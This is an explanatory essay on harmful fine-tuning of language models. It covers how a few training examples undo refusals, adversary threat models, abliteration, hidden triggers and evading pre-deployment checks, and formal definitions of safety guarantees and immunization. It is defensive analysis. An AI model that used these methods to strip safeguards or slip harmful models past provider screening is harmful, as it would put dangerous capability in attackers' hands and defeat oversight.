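# Can the safety of a language model be guaranteed when an adversary supplies its fine-tuning data?

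## How does fine-tuning undo a model's safety training?

Fine-tuning is the further training of a machine-learning model on a smaller dataset, usually to suit it to a particular task. Companies fine-tune language models, the programs behind chatbots, to make them write in a house style, for example, or turn plain requests into database queries. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, and in 2023 researchers showed that it can make a model stop refusing harmful requests, that ten training examples can be enough, and that this sometimes happens even when the people fine-tuning the model mean no harm.

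### Weights, loss and refusal

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for each token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. To write a reply, it picks a token, adds it to the text and runs again. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers that the program combines with the input at every stage of the computation. A modern chatbot has billions of weights, and training a model means adjusting them.

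Developers measure a model's error with a loss, usually minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. In each gradient step, the training program computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would rise or fall with a small change in each weight, and then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Each step normally uses a small batch of examples, and a full pass through the dataset is called an epoch.

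After pretraining on a large amount of text, a language model will continue almost any text, including harmful requests. In safety training, developers then train the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, followed by people's comparisons of alternative responses. They use these comparisons either to reward the kind of response people prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback) or directly in a loss function (direct preference optimisation). The resulting model declines most harmful requests. But its refusals depend on the same weights as its knowledge of grammar and chemistry, and it has no separate safety component that later training would leave unchanged.

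### What fine-tuning changes

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same machinery on new examples. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the objective as

minimise over Δθ:  Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

θ is the weights of the safety-trained model, and Δθ is the change to them. In conversation i, sᵢ is the system prompt, uᵢ is the user's message, and aᵢ is the answer the model should learn to give. Every term in the sum concerns examples in the dataset, so if the easiest way to lower the sum also makes refusals rarer on prompts outside the dataset, no term penalizes that.

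Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a variant that needs fewer computing resources because it freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to add to them. A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-16 correction to that matrix is the product of two thin matrices that together hold about 131,000 numbers.

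In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies prompts and a grader rather than example answers. The grader assigns a numeric reward to each response, as OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide explains, and the training run samples many answers and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI warns that a model with a 0% success rate at a task will not improve this way, and a model that always refused would never earn a reward for a harmful answer. Even so, *Token Buncher* (2025) found in experiments that harmful reinforcement training left models more likely to answer harmful requests than harmful supervised training did.

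### From upload to served model

Anyone with a model's weights can do all of this themselves, but many customers instead use a fine-tuning service, where the provider keeps the weights and does the training. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide, the customer uploads a file of at least ten examples, each a prompt with the desired output, then chooses a base model and starts a job that takes minutes or hours. The customer then receives an identifier for the new model and can send it requests like any other model. Before allowing deployment, OpenAI tests the finished model in 13 categories of harm and blocks it if too many responses in a category fail.

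OpenAI is leaving the fine-tuning business. According to its *Deprecations* page, the company closed the service to organisations new to fine-tuning in May 2026 and will accept no new jobs after January 6, 2027, though models already tuned will run until their base models retire. Other companies are expanding in this area. Amazon's cloud service now offers supervised, preference and reinforcement fine-tuning for Google's Gemma 4 (AWS, *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless model customization for Gemma 4 models*, 2026), and the start-up Thinking Machines built its first model, Inkling, with customisation as the selling point (Axios, *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*, 2026).

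### Measuring the damage

Most experiments report a harmfulness rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. Qi and colleagues built HEx-PHI, a test set that many later researchers adopted. It has 330 requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 scores each response from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the fraction that scores 5, so one response changes the rate by 0.3 percentage points.

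Rates from different papers don't always measure quite the same thing. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) used 50 requests and also scored answers on whether they were specific and convincing, so a model that agreed to help but then produced nonsense got a low score.

The second measure is utility, or how well the model does its legitimate job. If only safety counted, a provider could preserve every refusal by not fine-tuning the model. For mathematics problems, utility is the share of right answers; for summaries, it is usually a score for overlap with a human-written summary. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat on Samsum, a harmless collection of dialogues with summaries. The overlap score rose from 25.5 to 51.7, but the harmfulness rate also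 rose, from 1.5% to 23.4%.

### The first demonstrations

In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own service and Llama-2-7b-Chat using the weights Meta had released. They trained each model for five epochs on 10, 50 or 100 explicitly harmful examples, and for one epoch on ordinary instruction-following datasets.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, harmfulness rate before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
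|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 50 harmful examples | 1.8% → 87.0% | 0.3% → 80.3% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca (harmless) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (harmless) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (harmless, with images) | not applicable | 0% → 18.8% |

The ten-example job on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20. On Llama it took five gradient steps, against a safety-training effort that had used thousands or even millions of examples. None of the training examples appeared in the test set, so the models had not just memorised ten bad answers; they had become generally willing. (The starting rates differ between rows because each dataset came with its own standing instruction.)

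Surprisingly, Qi and colleagues found that models refused fewer harmful requests even after fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly, collections of everyday tasks that a customer would use to make an assistant more useful. Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened refusals further, but extra epochs did not necessarily do so. The models complied more often with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than with others. The researchers guessed that the model forgets its safety training as it learns something else, or that training for helpfulness conflicts with harmlessness, but they did not settle the question.

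The harm done by harmless data varies a great deal. The Samsum run that took Llama to 23.4% moved Google's Gemma-1.1-7B-IT only from 1.8% to 2.0%, and training on school mathematics problems barely affected either model. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports harmfulness rates of up to 85.7%, from a start near zero, after training on just 100 harmless examples. That is a worst case across several models and datasets, and the researchers had safety-trained some of the models themselves, so the figure may not apply to commercial systems. Still, the result shows that the problem did not end with GPT-3.5.

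### Does size help?

Bowen and colleagues found that larger models learned harmful behaviour from fine-tuning faster, on average, than smaller ones. They tested 24 open models from eight series, with between 1.5 and 72 billion weights. Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which at most 100 (2%) were harmful. After five epochs, the learned harmfulness score (on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.063 higher for each unit increase in the logarithm of the number of weights, with a standard error of 0.020. The trend also held when they tried to instil political bias. For hidden triggers, which are input patterns that switch on harmful behaviour in a model that otherwise looks safe, the trend was in the same direction but not statistically significant.

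All the open models in this study were fine-tuned with LoRA at rank 16, so a small change to the weights is enough to undo their safety training.

Google's Gemma 2 series went against the trend: its larger versions were less susceptible. Bowen and colleagues put the probability that this reversal is real at 96% for the harmful-request data after five epochs, but they note that the smallest Gemma 2 may simply be unusually weak. Later evidence is mixed. *No, of course I can!* (Kazdan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested a different attack. Its success rate on Llama 3 models rose from 24% at 1 billion weights to 56% at 8 billion and then levelled off, while its success rate on Gemma 2 stayed roughly flat. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey that ran many kinds of attack under one protocol, found no steady relation between size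 and susceptibility.

Scale doesn't reliably protect a model, and it may make it more vulnerable. The reason is less clear. Larger models learn most things from fewer examples, and that could include harmful behaviour. Refusal in particular could also be easier to remove from larger models. Bowen's experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

### The first few tokens

The best-known explanation of why refusal is so fragile is Qi and colleagues' 2024 argument that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response.

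The argument starts from how a probability for a whole answer breaks up:

P(harmful answer | request) = P(first token | request) × P(the rest | request, first token)

Safety training can make the left-hand side small by driving only the first factor towards zero, which amounts to teaching the model to open with "I cannot". The second factor can then remain high, and ordinary safety training does little to lower it. People who write example refusals don't start by complying and then switch to refusing. In reinforcement learning, once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening for the reward to penalise.

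Several measurements are consistent with safety training mainly affecting the first few tokens of a response. On the harmful test requests, 96.1% of Llama-2-7B-Chat's responses began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers supplied a refusal as the opening words for the base version of Llama-2-7B, which has had no safety training, its harmfulness rate fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the wording. They also compared the two models' predictions for each token of harmful answers, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The predictions differed sharply over the first few tokens and much less after that. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained model continued it 42.1% of the time.

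Fine-tuning on harmful examples seems to undo safety training mainly by changing how the model begins its answers. The safety-trained model assigns very low probability to a compliant opening, so the loss and gradients on those examples are largest at the first tokens, and the first few training steps mostly change the opening. Once the model begins by complying, the rest of the harmful answer follows, because safety training did little to reduce its probability given such an opening. With 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat's harmfulness rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Training methods that protect the first tokens reduce the damage, which also supports this explanation.

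Changes to the opening of a response don't fully explain how fine-tuning undoes safety training. Qi and colleagues trained a version of Llama to return to refusing even partway into a harmful answer, which cut the 42.1% to 2.8%. Fine-tuning on harmful data still undid its safety training, though less severely in several cases. Kazdan and colleagues found stronger evidence against the theory. They used innocuous-looking data to raise the harmfulness rate to 57% for GPT-4o and 72% for Claude Haiku, and the models still opened their responses by refusing, so the attack did not work by removing the opening refusal.

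Guo and colleagues looked inside the network, measuring at each layer how strongly the model's internal state favours refusal or compliance as it starts to respond. After harmless fine-tuning, the refusal signal still builds up through the middle and late layers, but a compliance signal rises earlier and ends up higher. By swapping internal states between the safe and fine-tuned models, they traced the switch from refusal to compliance mainly to the final layer. On this view, fine-tuning leaves the model's recognition of harm intact but breaks the link between recognition and refusal. That would explain why a few safety examples can restore refusals, and why a fixed refusal-style opening halved the harmfulness rate without retraining. These results hardly contradict the first-tokens account, since the measurements come from the first position of the response. In their tests, LoRA slowed the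 loss of safety when the dataset was small, but helped less as the dataset grew.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that even if the first gradient step points away from every direction in which safety is sensitive, the curvature of the loss bends later steps back towards them. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists "elasticity" as one candidate explanation, meaning a model's tendency to revert towards what it learned in its much larger pretraining. These accounts overlap, and nobody has yet shown that any one of them explains every case.

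### Why a guarantee?

Every number above measures the effect of one dataset on one model, using a fixed list of requests. That may be good enough for a customer acting in good faith, who can train, test, and add some safety examples if the rate has gone up. An adversary will choose the most damaging dataset, perhaps one that nobody has tested. Samsum affected Llama and Gemma differently, which shows how poorly one result predicts the next. None of the explanations lets a provider determine from an arbitrary file whether a model will still refuse harmful requests after training on it. Kazdan's attack succeeded against a model whose first tokens were exactly what would be considered safe under the leading theory.

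The ability to fit almost any data is also what customers pay for. A provider who wants to keep selling it and promise that the model will still refuse harmful requests needs a guarantee that covers every dataset an adversary might send. More test runs cannot provide this, because they can't cover datasets nobody has thought of.

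## Who is the adversary, and what do they control?

Which datasets a guarantee has to cover depends on who the adversary is. Someone who slips a few examples into a company's training data can do less than someone who writes the whole file, and someone who has downloaded the weights doesn't have to deal with a provider. Security researchers use the term "threat model" for a description of what an attacker can do and see, and the table lists four. Hardening, one of the defender's options in the table, means changing a model before release so that later harmful training is slow, costly or ineffective.

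| Adversary | Controls | Sees | Defender's options before training | During training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributor | Some examples in a dataset that someone else assembles | Usually neither the other examples nor the training run; perhaps the finished model's answers | Filter the data; limit the share from any one source | Use any training method, including ones that limit the influence of a few examples | Test the model; retrain without suspect data |
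| Customer | The whole dataset, the choice of base model and some training settings | Results of the provider's checks; the finished model's answers, but not its weights | Screen the file; harden the model | Limit changes to the weights; mix in safety examples | Test the model; refuse to serve it; filter its outputs; close the account |
| Customer who sets the reward | The prompts and the grader | The same, plus sampled answers and their rewards | Screen the prompts and the grader; harden the model | Watch the sampled answers; adjust the reward; stop the run | Same as for the customer |
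| Weight holder | The weights, the data and the whole training process | Everything, including the model's internal states | Harden the model; leave dangerous material out of its original training; keep the weights private | Nothing | Legal action and requests to take copies down |

The adversary might be a contributor who writes a few of the examples a company collects from contractors, public websites or its own users' conversations. The poisoning budget is the number of examples the contributor can add, remove or change. The idea comes from older research on data poisoning. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes the classic case in image recognition, where an attacker mixes mislabelled pictures into the training data so that the classifier makes mistakes. The company training the model is a victim, so it will cooperate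 with any defence, and it still has plenty of clean examples.

When the adversary is the customer, the fine-tuning data may contain no honest examples. Huang and colleagues describe the customer's file as a mixture in which a fraction p of the examples are harmful and the rest are ordinary. They also assume that the provider controls the safety training, the fine-tuning and the deployment, and has its own collections of harmful requests with both safe and harmful answers. These collections mustn't include the attacker's examples, because testing a defence on examples used to build it wouldn't show whether it works against new attacks. The provider could also repeat its safety training after every job, but Huang and colleagues say researchers usually rule this out because it costs too much and can worsen the model's performance on the task the customer paid for.

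OpenAI also lets customers fine-tune a model that an earlier fine-tuning job produced. A guarantee that allows a small loss of safety per job would therefore have to account for customers who run many jobs in a row.

A customer who sets the reward doesn't have to upload any harmful answers, because the model writes them during the run. OpenAI automatically screens the file of up to 50,000 prompts before reinforcement fine-tuning begins, but the same list of harmful requests could strengthen refusals or remove them, depending on which answers earn a reward. So the provider has to examine both the file and the grader, the program or language model that scores the answers. But the provider can also check every sampled answer before the model learns from it, which gives it another chance to stop the run.

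Someone who holds a model's weights can train it on anything, as often as their hardware allows. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute finding that a few dozen examples and a few minutes are enough to remove a model's safeguards. A weight holder may not need to train at all. In 2024, Andrew Arditi and colleagues found that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused, and people now remove that part directly, a method called "abliteration". The developer's last chance to act is before release, and some developers fine-tune their own models for harm at that stage to see how bad the result could be.

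The law does little to fill the gap. Gomes writes that, under European Commission guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's obligations only if the modification is significant, and that removing refusals takes too little computing to reach the threshold.

A customer can write any examples that a contributor could, and a weight holder can train on any file that a customer could upload. A model whose refusals survived every kind of training would therefore withstand fine-tuning by all three, though a weight holder could still remove the refusals by editing the weights directly. A defense that works against one of these adversaries may fail against another with more control.

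### A defence that works only against contributors

Suppose a company sorts its training examples into 101 groups, using a fixed rule that depends only on the example itself. It fine-tunes one copy of the model on each group and answers a request only if most of the copies would answer. If all the data were clean, 90 copies would refuse a particular harmful request and 11 would answer it. Each example a contributor adds goes into one group, so it can change at most one vote. After 39 added examples, the worst possible result is 51 refusals and 50 answers, so the system still refuses, and the contributor needs at least 40 examples to change the outcome.

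That guarantee holds whatever the added examples contain, even if the contributor knows exactly how the scheme works.

If the attacker is a customer who supplies the file, every group consists of the attacker's examples, and all 101 copies can learn to comply. The arithmetic is still correct, but it compares the result with what the copies would have done after training on clean data, and this file may not contain any. Using more groups doesn't help. A filter that removes examples unlike the rest of the dataset doesn't help either, because when every example is harmful, a harmful one doesn't stand out.

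### What the attacker wants

Most experiments measure a general loss of refusal, which is also the easiest result to detect because a model that answers every request will fail almost any safety test.

An attacker who wants help with one dangerous task only needs the model to answer requests about that task. On HEx-PHI, a model that answered every request in one of the 11 categories and refused all the others would have a harmfulness rate of 9.1%. If the attacker's subject matched only three requests, the rate would be 0.9%, below the 1.8% that GPT-3.5 Turbo scored before Qi and colleagues trained it on harmful examples. OpenAI's separate threshold for each category should help when a model fails across a whole category, but much less when it fails on one narrow subject.

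The attacker may also want to teach the model something dangerous that it didn't know. Preserving the model's refusals then solves only part of the provider's problem, because anyone who later gets past them can use what the model learned.

A third possible goal is a hidden trigger, which leaves refusals in place for everyone who doesn't know it. A contributor could use the trigger to privately misuse a model that somebody else trained and runs. A customer could use it to get a harmful model through pre-deployment tests. A weight holder has no tests to pass, but might want to hand out a copy that other people will trust. Testers can't try every trigger, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ possible sequences of just three tokens.

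Huang and colleagues suggest a different motive: getting the provider into trouble. The customer uploads harmful data, asks the resulting model harmful questions and then points out that the answers came from the provider's servers. They mention SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that never became law, as the kind of regulation that could make this worthwhile. One sufficiently bad answer might be enough for such an attacker, so a low average harmfulness rate might not protect the provider.

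These attacks don't have to make the model worse at its legitimate task. Huang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and mixed different shares of harmful examples into the data. The model became more harmful as the share rose, while its accuracy on the reviews hardly changed. A provider who tested only the customer's task would have missed the increase in harmfulness.

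### Users who weaken safety by accident

Huang and colleagues consider accidents more common than attacks. In their example, a customer gathers data from its own business and uploads it without noticing that some of it is harmful. The Samsum and Alpaca experiments showed that even a file with nothing harmful in it can weaken a model's refusals.

Accidental damage can be as great as damage from an attack, but it is much easier to manage. A well-meaning customer will usually let the provider add safety examples, and will want to know if the model fails a check. More importantly, this customer didn't choose the data with the safety test in mind, so if the model refuses 98% of a few hundred varied harmful requests, it will probably refuse most similar ones. The same score is much weaker evidence about an adversary's model, because the adversary may have chosen data that makes the model unsafe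 in ways the test doesn't cover.

A defence that prevents nine tenths of accidental damage would be well worth using, but it might prevent none of the damage an adversary causes deliberately.

### What counts as sophisticated?

For a guarantee, a sophisticated attacker is one who knows how the defence works, tunes the attack to get past it, tries again after a failure and has a stated amount of data and computing power. Researchers call someone who designs an attack around a known defence an adaptive attacker. Cryptographers also assume that attackers know how their systems work, and try to keep only the key secret. A defence that depends on its design staying secret may work for years, but nobody can prove that it will.

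The fraction of harmful examples, p, doesn't capture an attacker who designs the data to get past the defence. Kazdan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on data that looked innocuous, and it then answered 57% of harmful requests. A provider counting visibly harmful examples could have put p close to zero. An experiment that mixes 10% openly harmful examples into ordinary data at random simulates an attacker who ignores the defence, so it is weak evidence about how the defence would perform against one who adapts to it.

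An attacker who can retry may eventually get past a check that usually works. Suppose a provider catches 95% of harmful jobs, and each attempt is independent of the others. An attacker who submits 20 jobs has a 64% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.95²⁰). Real attempts aren't independent. The provider can lower the attacker's odds by closing the account after the first few attempts, but the attacker can also improve them by learning from each failure.

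Providers often explain those failures. OpenAI tells customers which safety categories their model failed. According to its March 2025 documentation, Microsoft listed the types of harm it detected in a rejected training file and didn't charge for the failed job. Honest customers need this information. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer insisted that a rejected file was clean and complained that the company had never clearly explained what triggers a block. But attackers receive the same explanations, so a provider can't easily help honest customers without also helping attackers.

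The definition must also include a budget, because an adversary who has the weights and unlimited data and computing power could train a harmful model from scratch. Realistic budgets are larger than those in many experiments. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) lists a training price of $25 per million tokens, so one pass over 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each cost $125. That is over 600 times what Qi and colleagues paid for their ten-example job, but almost anyone with a serious purpose could still afford it.

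### Fine-tuning services in late 2026

Fewer and fewer customers can fine-tune OpenAI's models. OpenAI stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers in May 2026, and on July 2 it stopped accepting jobs from organisations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. All new jobs end on January 6, 2027. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 shut down on January 14, together with their fine-tuned versions, so a model trained from either of them just before the cutoff would run for about a week. Reinforcement fine-tuning was due to end sooner, because OpenAI offered it only for o4-mini and scheduled that model and its fine-tuned version to shut down on October 23, 2026.

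OpenAI's stated reasons for ending self-serve fine-tuning are commercial and technical. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes an email in which OpenAI told developers that newer models follow instructions and formats much better, that prompting is now "cheaper and faster", and that it therefore sees fewer uses that require fine-tuning. OpenAI doesn't mention safety in the quoted passages, and there is no good reason to infer a safety motive.

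OpenAI screens training files and tests finished models. In 2024 it said that it also continuously ran automated safety evaluations on fine-tuned models and monitored how customers used them. Microsoft described similar checks in 2025, one on the training data and another on the finished model before deployment.

Google still lets customers fine-tune its Gemini models. Customers choose whether to evaluate the model after training, according to Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, so that evaluation can't stop an adversary. Google also offers LoRA and full fine-tuning for open models such as Llama 3.1, according to Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*. Amazon's customers can fine-tune Anthropic's Claude, Sawers reports. Amazon's newer service for Gemma 4 includes reinforcement fine-tuning, so customers will still be able to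 set the reward after o4-mini is gone. Huang and colleagues listed the French company Mistral among the providers of fine-tuning in 2024.

Unlike OpenAI, Thinking Machines is expanding access to fine-tuning. Its fine-tuning service, Tinker, became generally available in December 2025. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the launch added Kimi K2, an open model with a trillion weights, and a tool for sending test prompts to a model during training. Developers use the tool to check whether training is working, and an adversary could do the same.

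Customers can also use Tinker to fine-tune Inkling, whose full weights are on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, as Axios reported. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) bars users from making weapons or malicious code with the model, or removing its safeguards for prohibited purposes. No technical check enforces these contract terms. A check on Tinker would stop only people who couldn't train Inkling elsewhere, but for very large models that may be many people, since few attackers own the hardware to train a trillion weights.

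The contributor is harder to track, because people can become contributors without signing up for a service. Sawers quotes Laurie Voss of the software company Arize, who argues that most developers have stopped training models, while a small elite trains more than ever by running continuous reinforcement learning on their own live products. If those companies train on what their users do, any user could contribute training data.

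### Open models without safeguards

Weight holders are already active on a large scale. In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). That is a small fraction of the site's public models, which numbered over two million by 2025. But the number of uploads is a poor guide to the number of users, because one uploader can post many versions of the same model, any number of people can download each one, and private copies aren't counted. The tags also don't show how many uploaders used fine-tuning and how many edited the weights directly.

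Hugging Face prohibits models designed to gain unauthorised access to systems or generate malicious code. It is less clear whether a general-purpose model breaks that rule just because someone has removed its refusals. In early October the company took down a version of the open model GLM-5.3 that its creator had advertised for offensive hacking. Another version by the same creator stayed up, and in the creator's own tests it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests.

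These models can do damage. Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 in September and found that it developed working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, it complied with every harmful request after the researchers removed its safety restrictions. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, replies that this process, called abliteration, only turns a model into "an answering machine", and that people don't necessarily use the result for harm. That is fair, but people who do intend harm can also get these models.

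An attacker who is content with an open model doesn't need to deceive a fine-tuning provider. So the threat from malicious customers matters most when the provider's model can do something that the best open models can't.

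## What would count as a guarantee?

Security researchers usually write a guarantee as a game between a defender and an attacker, because that means spelling out who moves first and what each side knows. For fine-tuning, the game goes like this:

1. The defender fixes a procedure P. For a provider, P covers preparing the model, screening the file, training, testing and filtering answers.
2. The attacker, who knows P, chooses a dataset D from an allowed class.
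3. The defender runs P on D and gets a model M.
4. The attacker sends M up to k prompts, choosing each one after reading the earlier answers.

The attacker wins if any answer is harmful. P is safe against a class of attackers 𝒜 if

for every A in 𝒜:  Pr[at least one of the k answers is harmful] ≤ ε

"For every A" includes attackers who use methods nobody has thought of yet. The probability comes only from chance events inthe game, such as the order of the training batches and the sampling of tokens. The guarantee must hold for each attacker separately, so one attack that works breaks it, however many others fail. ε has to cover all k answers together, because attackers can repeat a prompt just as they can resubmit a rejected job.

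The defender has to choose the procedure P first. P may respond to the file, but its rule for responding can't change once the attacker has seen it. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) describes a defence under an even stricter version of this order, in which the provider prepares a single robust model before any customer's data arrives. If the defender could instead pick a new procedure for each attacker, the guarantee would mean almost nothing, because the defender could defeat any particular harmful file by picking a procedure that deletes it.

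Against a weight holder, the attacker does the training as well, and P shrinks to whatever the developer does before release.

An average over training runs can also mislead. A 1% chance of harm could mean that every run produces a model that answers one harmful request in 100, or that one run in 100 produces a model that answers them all. In the second case, the attacker can resubmit the same file until a run produces the harmful model. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a bound which depends on a random training process must specify whether it holds for every released model, on average, or with a stated probability.

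### Why utility has to be in the definition

A provider can win the game by turning every customer away, or by serving a model that refuses every request. To rule out these victories, a guarantee needs a second condition:

for every honest dataset D in 𝓑:  U(P(D)) ≥ U(P₀(D)) − δ

Here P₀ is ordinary fine-tuning, U is the score on the customer's task, and δ is the loss of quality the customer will accept.

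The two conditions cover different people, attackers in 𝒜 and honest customers in 𝓑, and they can conflict when both could send the same file. A chemical company might submit its laboratory notes for honest work, and an attacker might submit the same notes as a step towards a weapon. P receives identical data, so unless it has other information about the customer, it has to treat them alike. The resulting model must be good at the company's chemistry but useless to the attacker, which may be impossible for some datasets.

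### The immunization conditions

Rosati and colleagues (2024), in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, set out what a defence would have to achieve when the attacker holds the weights. The defender picks a measure of harmfulness and a threshold φ that it must not exceed. A model is immunized if it meets these conditions:

| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Resistance | Strong: harmfulness stays at or below φ however long the attacker trains. Weak: it stays there for at least a stated number of training steps. |
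| Stability | The model does harmless tasks about as well as it did before immunization. |
| Generalization | Resistance also holds for harmful examples that the defender didn't use to build the defence. |
| Trainability (optional) | The model learns a harmless new task in about as many steps as the original would. |

A defence can generalize at two levels. One built on some toxic text might resist training on other toxic text (in-domain), or also on different material, such as answers to harmful questions (cross-domain). Researchers can't test every dataset, so they test generalization instead. They can leave one category of harm out when they build the defence and then attack with that category. A theorem covering all datasets would make the generalization condition unnecessary.

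Trainability is optional because a model that nobody can fine-tune is still protected. But according to the paper, people would have innocent reasons to remove the protection from such a model. A company that sells fine-tuning does need trainability, because its customers pay to train the model.

The framework covers supervised fine-tuning but not reinforcement learning or direct edits to the weights. It also assumes that the attacker lacks the resources to train a comparable model from scratch.

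### One attack or a whole family

Many defences come with evidence about one particular attack. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues give a definition that separates this from something stronger. For an attack A, let τ(A) be the number of training steps before the model's expected loss on the harmful data falls to a chosen threshold. A certificate is a number B, computed from the released model, with

B ≤ τ(A) for every attack A in a stated family

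A certificate is attack-relative if the family contains only one attack, and robust if it contains more. For a robust certificate, B can be no larger than the time the fastest attack in the family takes.

The difference can be large. In one experiment, these researchers removed a skill from a small language model, and further training took 280 steps to bring it back. They then rewrote the weights in a way that left the model's answers exactly the same, and the skill came back in 25 steps. A certificate of 200 steps would have been true of the original attack and false for any family that included both. (The rewriting takes some computation too, so a bound on the attacker's total cost would have to count it.)

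Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* that four immunization methods gave substantially less protection when they changed just one part of the attack, whether the harmful data, the way of adapting the model, or the starting weights. In many cases, the immunized model relearned the harmful ability nearly as well as an unprotected one. Most of these tests used image models, but some used language models.

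Even a robust certificate does not cover attacks outside the family it was proved for. If a proof assumes that the attacker uses ordinary gradient descent, the attacker can switch to Newton's method, which also uses the curvature of the loss. The 2024 immunization paper recommends testing this kind of change.

### Safe, or no less safe than before?

The inequality at the start of this section is an absolute guarantee, which limits how often the fine-tuned model does harm. A relative guarantee limits how much worse the fine-tuned model is than the reference model, the trusted model before fine-tuning. A relative guarantee is easier to achieve, and arguably fairer to the provider, because the fine-tuning service didn't cause the problem if a clever prompt already gets a harmful answer from the reference model.

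But a relative guarantee allows every fault the reference model already has. It can also miss knowledge that the model gains from fine-tuning. If the reference model answers a dangerous technical question with nonsense and the fine-tuned model answers it correctly, a test that counts only refusals will show no change.

*Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) defines "no worse than the reference model" mathematically. It uses a set of prompts with safe replies and measures how much fine-tuning raises the loss on each safe reply. The increase must be at most τ on at least a fraction 1 − α of the examples. The main experiments use τ = 0.1 and α = 0.05, so on at least 95% of the examples, the safe reply can become at most about 10% less likely.

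They also prove that limiting the average rise in loss isn't enough. Suppose the limit is 0.1. If the loss rose by 1.1 on 9% of the prompts and didn't change on the rest, the average rise would be 0.099 and the model would pass, even though the safe reply would be only a third as likely as before on those 9%.

An attacker would target that 9%. The same objection applies, less severely, to Entesari and Fazlyab's own condition, which leaves 5% of the examples unprotected and doesn't cover prompts outside the collection. The condition is a sensible goal for a customer acting in good faith, but in the game the attacker chooses the prompts.

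### Making harm expensive

Strong resistance would make harmful training impossible, while weak resistance only sets a minimum on the effort it takes. Weak resistance isn't necessarily a flaw, since most encryption offers the same kind of promise and anyone with enough time could break it by trying every key. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) states that its defence, BECON, "slows harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it", and that stronger resistance reduces overall performance.

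A defence that makes attacks more expensive should be judged by the absolute cost to the attacker. If a defence made Qi and colleagues' $0.20 job a thousand times more expensive, the attacker would still pay only about $200. There's also no point in raising the cost above that of getting an equally capable model without safeguards, because the attacker would get that model instead.

A minimum number of training steps isn't a minimum price either, because a step of LoRA costs less than a step of full fine-tuning.

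### What a clean test proves

Suppose a tester samples n answers to one prompt and finds none of them harmful. The Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way to bound an unknown probability from repeated trials, gives an upper limit of

1 − (α/2)^(1/n)

where 1 − α is the confidence level. With 1,000 clean answers and 99% confidence, the true probability of harm could still be as high as 0.53%. Getting the limit down to one in a million would take about 5.3 million clean answers.

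That covers only one prompt, one model and one set of sampling options. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) sampled answers to the same prompt at two temperatures. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common. They saw no harmful answers at 0.7 and four at 1.0. An attacker may be able to change the temperature, and will certainly change the prompt and the training data.

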